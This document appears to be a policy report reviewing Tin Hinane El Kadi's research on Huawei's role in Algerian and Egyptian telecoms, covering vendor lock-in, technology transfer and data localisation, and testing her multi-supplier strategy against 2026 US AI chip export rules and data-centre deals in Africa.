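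Like Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco guard their intellectual property, import most of their components and leave local firms with minor subcontracts. Subcontractors saw no notable difference between Chinese and Western companies. But at the time of El Kadi's fieldwork, the Western firms had Algerian or Egyptian chief executives, while Huawei and ZTE had Chinese ones, although both were promoting more local managers. She says she lacked the access to compare the companies systematically. Her evidence is enough to reject the idea that Chinese firms are unusually secretive, but not enough to rank the companies.

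Huawei's customers sometimes gave up the chance to learn. Sonatrach, Algeria's state energy company, and Egypt's National Research Centre each built and ran its own data centre, but both later handed the management and expansion to Huawei because they expected it to be more efficient. They may have been right, but their own engineers lost practice in running and expanding a data centre.

### Standards and the cost of leaving

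A technology can become a de facto standard without any formal decision, because installed equipment and trained staff depend on it. Microsoft Windows is a familiar example. In El Kadi's account, Huawei's training and equipment reinforce each other in this way. Students certify in Huawei systems, employers buy more Huawei equipment because engineers trained on it are easy to hire, and the next students have more reason to take the same certificate. The economist Brian Arthur called this increasing returns to adoption, and warned that it can keep a technology in place after a better one appears.

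Huawei's equipment in Algeria's fibre network makes it harder to switch suppliers. Technicians normally need separate testing instruments to find a break in a fibre cable. Huawei builds the test into the equipment at the operator's end of the line, so staff can locate a fault remotely within minutes, which is useful in a country as large as Algeria. But the test works only with Huawei's own terminals and management software. An Ericsson engineer told El Kadi that an operator that used Ericsson equipment for part of the network would lose the monitoring: "We can't just swap out one piece for another." He works for a competitor, but interviewees at Algérie Télécom gave a similar account. They had chosen Huawei and ZTE in 2020 largely because the new equipment would work with what the two companies had already installed.

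El Kadi's argument about the certificates is weaker. She writes that students trained on Huawei systems do not gain transferable skills, because Huawei and Cisco routers use different commands. But she also says that both companies teach much the same things, including network configuration, routing and security. An engineer who understands routing has to learn new commands to change supplier, but does not have to start again. Huawei has paid for resellers with Cisco qualifications to retrain on its products. One student found equipment from several suppliers during a first-year internship at a state-owned Algerian company, and mostly Huawei equipment there by the final year.

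So customers and engineers switch when somebody covers the cost. That cost is low for an engineer but very high for a national network, and few Western companies are offering to pay it. In May 2026, Semafor's *China’s Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* argued that governments across the continent would rely heavily on a few firms for maintenance, modernisation and training, and that American alternatives were scarce.

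### Are technologies neutral?

El Kadi's account of lock-in is hard to reconcile with her statement in a January 2025 study of the Gulf that "technologies are neutral tools" whose effects depend on how people use and regulate them. In her thesis, dated ten months later, she says that infrastructure is "not merely a passive conduit" for rules made elsewhere. It comes with standards and operating procedures that affect what a government can later decide.

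The two statements are compatible because they address different questions. In the Gulf study, she was responding to people who expect Chinese data centres to make a country's internet more authoritarian, and she argued that the supplier's nationality does not determine whether this happens. According to the thesis, equipment from any large supplier, Western or Chinese, ties the buyer to that supplier's products. A government can therefore remain free to censor or not, yet find it expensive to buy its next network from another supplier.

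"Neutral" is still the wrong word, because a monitoring system that stops working when a rival's equipment arrives is not neutral between Huawei and Ericsson. But in places the thesis overstates the political influence of Chinese equipment, which it describes as spreading a "distinct technopolitical regime", meaning a system of devices, standards, norms and values. El Kadi documents the devices and technical standards well, but she has much less evidence that political values travel with them, and one of her own examples suggests that they may not. The Soviet Union tried to keep control over Eastern Europe's nuclear industry through the designs it exported, but according to research she cites, it failed because the receiving countries organised the work in their own ways.

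### Studies that found more learning

Some researchers have been more positive about Chinese telecoms firms. In Nigeria, Motolani Agbebi found that trained employees had left Huawei for other ventures and that the company had more than 500 local partners, many of which received training. Ran Li and Kee-Cheok Cheong concluded that Huawei and ZTE passed on technology in Malaysia through university courses that led to company certificates. Henry Tugendhat, however, reported from Kenya and Nigeria that Huawei limited what it shared "by design", and a study of Tanzania found some training but few ties to local suppliers. El Kadi reviews all of these studies and mostly sides with Tugendhat.

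Part of the disagreement is about what counts as technology transfer. Li and Cheong count a course that ends in a Huawei certificate, while El Kadi looks at what graduates can do with the certificate and says they can mostly maintain Huawei equipment. Differences between countries cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Agbebi and Tugendhat both worked in Nigeria and reached different conclusions. El Kadi's standard is better for a government that wants its own technology firms, although a graduate who needs a job may reasonably be content with the certificate.

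The answer could also change with time, because El Kadi's fieldwork lasted about three years and she notes that a country may need decades to absorb complex technology. Some of the students she met in 2021 may yet start companies. To find out, researchers would have to follow the academies' graduates and a similar group trained by Cisco for about ten years, and record where they worked and what their employers learned to make.

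## El Kadi's proposed strategy and the test of AI

El Kadi ends her thesis by arguing that competition between the United States and China gives developing countries more bargaining power, but that without an active industrial policy they may fall into "a new layer of dependency". Chinese state banks, the American development finance agency and European lenders want to fund digital projects, so a government can press each for lower interest rates or more training. She calls this freedom of choice "limited yet meaningful", and expects the results to depend on a country's market size, skills and domestic firms.

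### Buying from several suppliers

El Kadi first recommends that countries avoid relying on one supplier. Competing suppliers should offer better prices, and a country with several is less exposed if one raises its charges or falls under sanctions.

Bagwandeen makes a similar case for technological non-alignment in *How Should African Countries Respond to the Re-Emergence of Techno-Geopolitics?*, arguing that African states can avoid becoming "pawns" by combining vendors where possible. The example is Safaricom, Kenya's partly state-owned mobile operator, which kept Huawei in its 5G plans despite American pressure. WeeTracker (2021) called it the first African operator to use Huawei and Nokia in a single 5G deal.

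Nokia remains a supplier to Safaricom. Techweez (2025) reported in October that a new agreement between Nokia and Vodafone, a major Safaricom shareholder, would strengthen the Kenyan company's 5G network. Vodafone buys Nokia equipment for networks across Europe and Africa, which suggests an ordinary commercial explanation for Safaricom's use of both Nokia and Huawei. When Safaricom once suspended its Huawei-powered 5G rollout, the China Global South Project's *Safaricom’s Decision to Suspend Its Huawei-Powered 5G Network* likewise attributed the decision to business rather than geopolitics. Having two suppliers protects Safaricom whatever its motives were, but a commercial motive would make its case weaker evidence that African governments can plan such an outcome.

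Smaller operators would find it harder than Safaricom to split their orders between suppliers. Suppliers want to keep Safaricom as a customer, but an operator that needs Huawei's loan to build a network can't easily give half the order to Nokia. Running two systems also requires more spare parts and training, and some functions, such as the fault monitoring in Algeria's fibre network, don't work across brands.

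Bagwandeen expects non-alignment to bring African countries more investment and development. El Kadi considers diversification only a start. Her fieldwork supports this view, because Algeria and Egypt already dealt with Chinese, European and American firms, and the firms all guarded their knowledge.

### Technology transfer and local firms

El Kadi wants governments to sign contracts that require foreign companies to help local ones learn. Foreign and local companies would bid together for large projects, and the winners would divide the work, with set payments and clear terms for technology transfer. A local firm that now only lays cable might then help design the network. Joint ventures would also need rules on local content, a lesson she draws from the Algiers phone factory.

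El Kadi's proposals cover workers' skills as well as contracts. Governments could help local companies match multinationals' salaries, so that experienced managers join them and bring their knowledge. She also says universities should teach principles that apply to any supplier's equipment. She recommends Brazil's industrial training service, SENAI, as a model, which designs its courses with employers.

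A supplier may sign such terms and still teach little, and a government that urgently needs equipment and credit has few ways to punish it. Including an inexperienced local partner could also delay the building of a network. El Kadi criticises Algeria and Egypt for putting efficiency ahead of learning, but people waiting for an internet connection might make the same choice.

El Kadi's model for local firms is China. She advises governments to give promising technology companies enough finance and to shield them from "overly fierce competition". Measures like these, together with public procurement and training, make up what she calls digital industrial policy. She acknowledges the main difficulty, that few countries have a home market as large as China's; Algeria, for example, has about 44 million consumers.

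The state also has to choose the right firms and withdraw protection from those that fail. El Kadi's own research gives some cause for doubt. She writes that many policymakers involved in Huawei's data-centre deal with Algeria's Sonatrach later went to jail for mismanaging public funds.

Egypt might begin with smaller public contracts for local firms, which would be cheaper than creating a national champion. It already has experienced data-centre builders, including MCS and EGID, but local firms told El Kadi that public tenders excluded them by setting needlessly high requirements. Officials at the telecoms regulator answered that the firms lacked "business drive". Smaller contracts would test which side was right. India has gone further. In 2024 its central bank invited only local companies with cloud experience to bid for a service for financial institutions, though India, too, has a large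 market.

### Bargaining as a region

El Kadi proposes regional cooperation to overcome the small size of national markets. Countries that pool their demand can offer suppliers a market worth competing for, and common rules on data and cybersecurity would help local firms sell across borders. She points to the African Continental Free Trade Area and to plans for an African digital single market by 2030.

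In her Global Economic Governance Programme interview, however, El Kadi said that African countries were competing for technology investment more than cooperating, sometimes in "a race to the bottom". Morocco and Algeria are divided over Western Sahara and Morocco's normalisation of relations with Israel. She said their quarrel had made a united Maghreb impossible, and called the region the least economically integrated in the world.

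Even friendly neighbours would have a reason to compete for data centres by offering cheaper electricity or tax breaks, because the jobs and tax revenue go mainly to the host country. All of them might do better if they all refused. A bloc would need some way to share the gains or penalise members that offered such deals. Agreeing on standard contract terms would require less trust than buying together and might be a more realistic start.

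### Advice to Western governments

El Kadi urges Western governments to start from developing countries' needs in infrastructure, finance and training rather than the aim of countering China. She uses the Clean Network as her example of the wrong approach. In *Technology for Whom and for What?*, Garcia (2025), writing from inside Brazil's foreign ministry, makes a similar case for technology diplomacy centred on development. The Georgetown Security Studies Review found that American development finance and sanctions pressure had not changed the domestic conditions that favoured Chinese contracts in Kenya and Ethiopia.

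Her advice is sensible, but some of the Western money exists because of rivalry with China. El Kadi describes the G7's 2022 infrastructure partnership as a direct response to the Belt and Road. Legislators who vote for funds to compete with Beijing may not vote for them just to improve Egyptian broadband. Her strategy depends on that competition, so governments that follow it may have to accept useful offers made for reasons they dislike.

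### Why storing data at home is not enough

El Kadi estimated in the interview that about 33 African governments restrict or set conditions on sending data abroad. Some have adopted data localisation, a legal requirement to store certain data inside the country. She said Senegal was the first African country to copy China's requirement that all servers be within the national borders. Senegal moved its government data and digital platforms from foreign servers to a data centre that Huawei built with a Chinese loan of 46 billion CFA francs (about €70 million).

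The move put the data under Senegalese jurisdiction, but Senegal still depended on a foreign company's technology. El Kadi's account of Egypt's National Research Centre, which gave up running its own data centre, shows how such dependence can develop. In 2016 the research centre began moving its data back from servers around the world to equipment spread over 16 buildings and run by 11 engineers. Multinationals hired away its qualified staff, maintenance was expensive and the system could not expand. The research centre turned to Huawei in 2017.

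Several Egyptian engineers at Huawei told El Kadi that running the new system gave the company continuous access to the stored data. A recent recruit described cleaning and analysing data on customers' servers to give them useful findings. Customers may want this service, and El Kadi says there is no evidence that Huawei directly exploits the data of the research centre or Sonatrach. But customers have to trust the company not to misuse its access.

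Moving to another provider is also difficult because Huawei's cloud software, though it resembles widely used open systems, adds proprietary features. El Kadi notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do much the same, so an American cloud would not solve the problem. She still considers localisation a step in the right direction, provided local engineers and firms learn to run the systems.

### Is neutrality an illusion?

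Khan (2026), in *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?*, argues that a government's neutrality becomes "largely rhetorical" once its institutions depend on one country's cloud, chips, models and cybersecurity, even if it calls itself non-aligned. This is a strong objection to non-alignment as a diplomatic slogan, but a weaker one to El Kadi's strategy, because she also regards dependence as the danger. Khan's remedies of several suppliers, shared regional computing and local training resemble hers. He adds a legal right to change vendors and a requirement that customers be able to take their data with them, which would address the problem at the Egyptian research centre.

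They would both have governments mix suppliers, but it is unclear whether AI allows this. In the interview, El Kadi said developing countries "haven't had to choose between any of these big players so far". She said this before the current US chip rules, and most of the events below came after her thesis. Their implications for her strategy are therefore this report's inference rather than her stated view.

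### Chips

Countries and companies have the least choice when it comes to advanced chips. In December 2023, Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Gulf governments could still buy cloud services from both American and Chinese firms, but even a rich Gulf company could not keep Chinese hardware and be sure of getting American chips.

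The US government extended its controls in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

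According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure the US uses for chip controls. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster for an AI developer. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

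These provisions don't stop a country from combining a Huawei mobile network with American AI chips. But a data centre that relies on American chips can no longer freely sell large amounts of computing power to both American and Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, so one careless operator could expose a whole country to these measures.

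Another provision may matter more for El Kadi's aim of building local firms. Washington now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can bring into Brazil without one.

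### Data centres

Washington is also trying to sell more AI abroad. Its export programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which can include everything from chips to models. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that the programme had drawn three times as many applications as officials expected. By November the Commerce Department had chosen 33 consortia, which receive priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

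The programme gives governments the kind of American offer El Kadi said they had lacked. But buying a full package is the opposite of buying each layer from the best supplier. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, in which case it would add little to a buyer's bargaining power.

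Kenya's experience shows that accepting one side's offer does not guarantee a data centre either. Microsoft and G42 had backed a $1 billion project there, but Semafor reported in May 2026 that it would not go ahead, citing comments by President William Ruto. Semafor's Africa editor said such projects are generally difficult because credit is expensive and customers have limited purchasing power. Those obstacles would remain even if Kenya sided entirely with Washington.

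Other American deals are larger. *US beats China on Africa data centers and AI infrastructure deals* (2026), a republished Fox News report, described a $6.2 billion agreement for a data centre and hydropower plant in Lesotho, the largest transaction in the country's history. Given what happened in Kenya, it would be unwise to count such projects before they are built.

The UAE offers a third source of money. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, cites its $1 billion agreement with Ghana for an AI hub and suggests that the UAE could help African countries diversify. If Emirati companies depend on American chips, as G42 does, their money would diversify a country's investors more than its technology. Okolo also cites an estimate that Chinese companies are paying for ten times as much new generating capacity in Africa as the US is. A country could therefore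 run American chips on electricity from a Chinese-built plant. Mixing suppliers remains easier for a data centre's surrounding infrastructure, such as power, than for the technology inside it.

### Models

AI models are the easiest layer to mix, and they give developers more freedom than any buyer of a mobile network has. Ninsiima Melissa (2026) reports in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* that developers in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria increasingly use Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Adapting such a model takes far less computing power and data than building one from scratch. A developer can also use an American model for one task and a Chinese model for another, and the supplier cannot switch off a copy the developer has already downloaded.

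Chen and Sukhatme, in *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, describe a similar "mix and match" approach in farming. Kenyan and South African start-ups use American capital and research, while Chinese universities work with African ones on detecting pests and crop diseases. They also warn that DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so a school or news service would need to test a model before relying on it.

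El Kadi wrote in January 2025 that open models could help firms in developing countries become "active innovators". Open models look promising by the standard she applied to Huawei's academies, because an engineer who adapts one to a local language learns methods that also work on other models. But the engineer still needs chips, and Okolo cites a UN Development Programme analysis that found only about 5 percent of African AI researchers had the computing power they needed. The rest relied on shared or free tools such as Google Colab, so a developer using a Chinese model may still be running it on an American company's computers.
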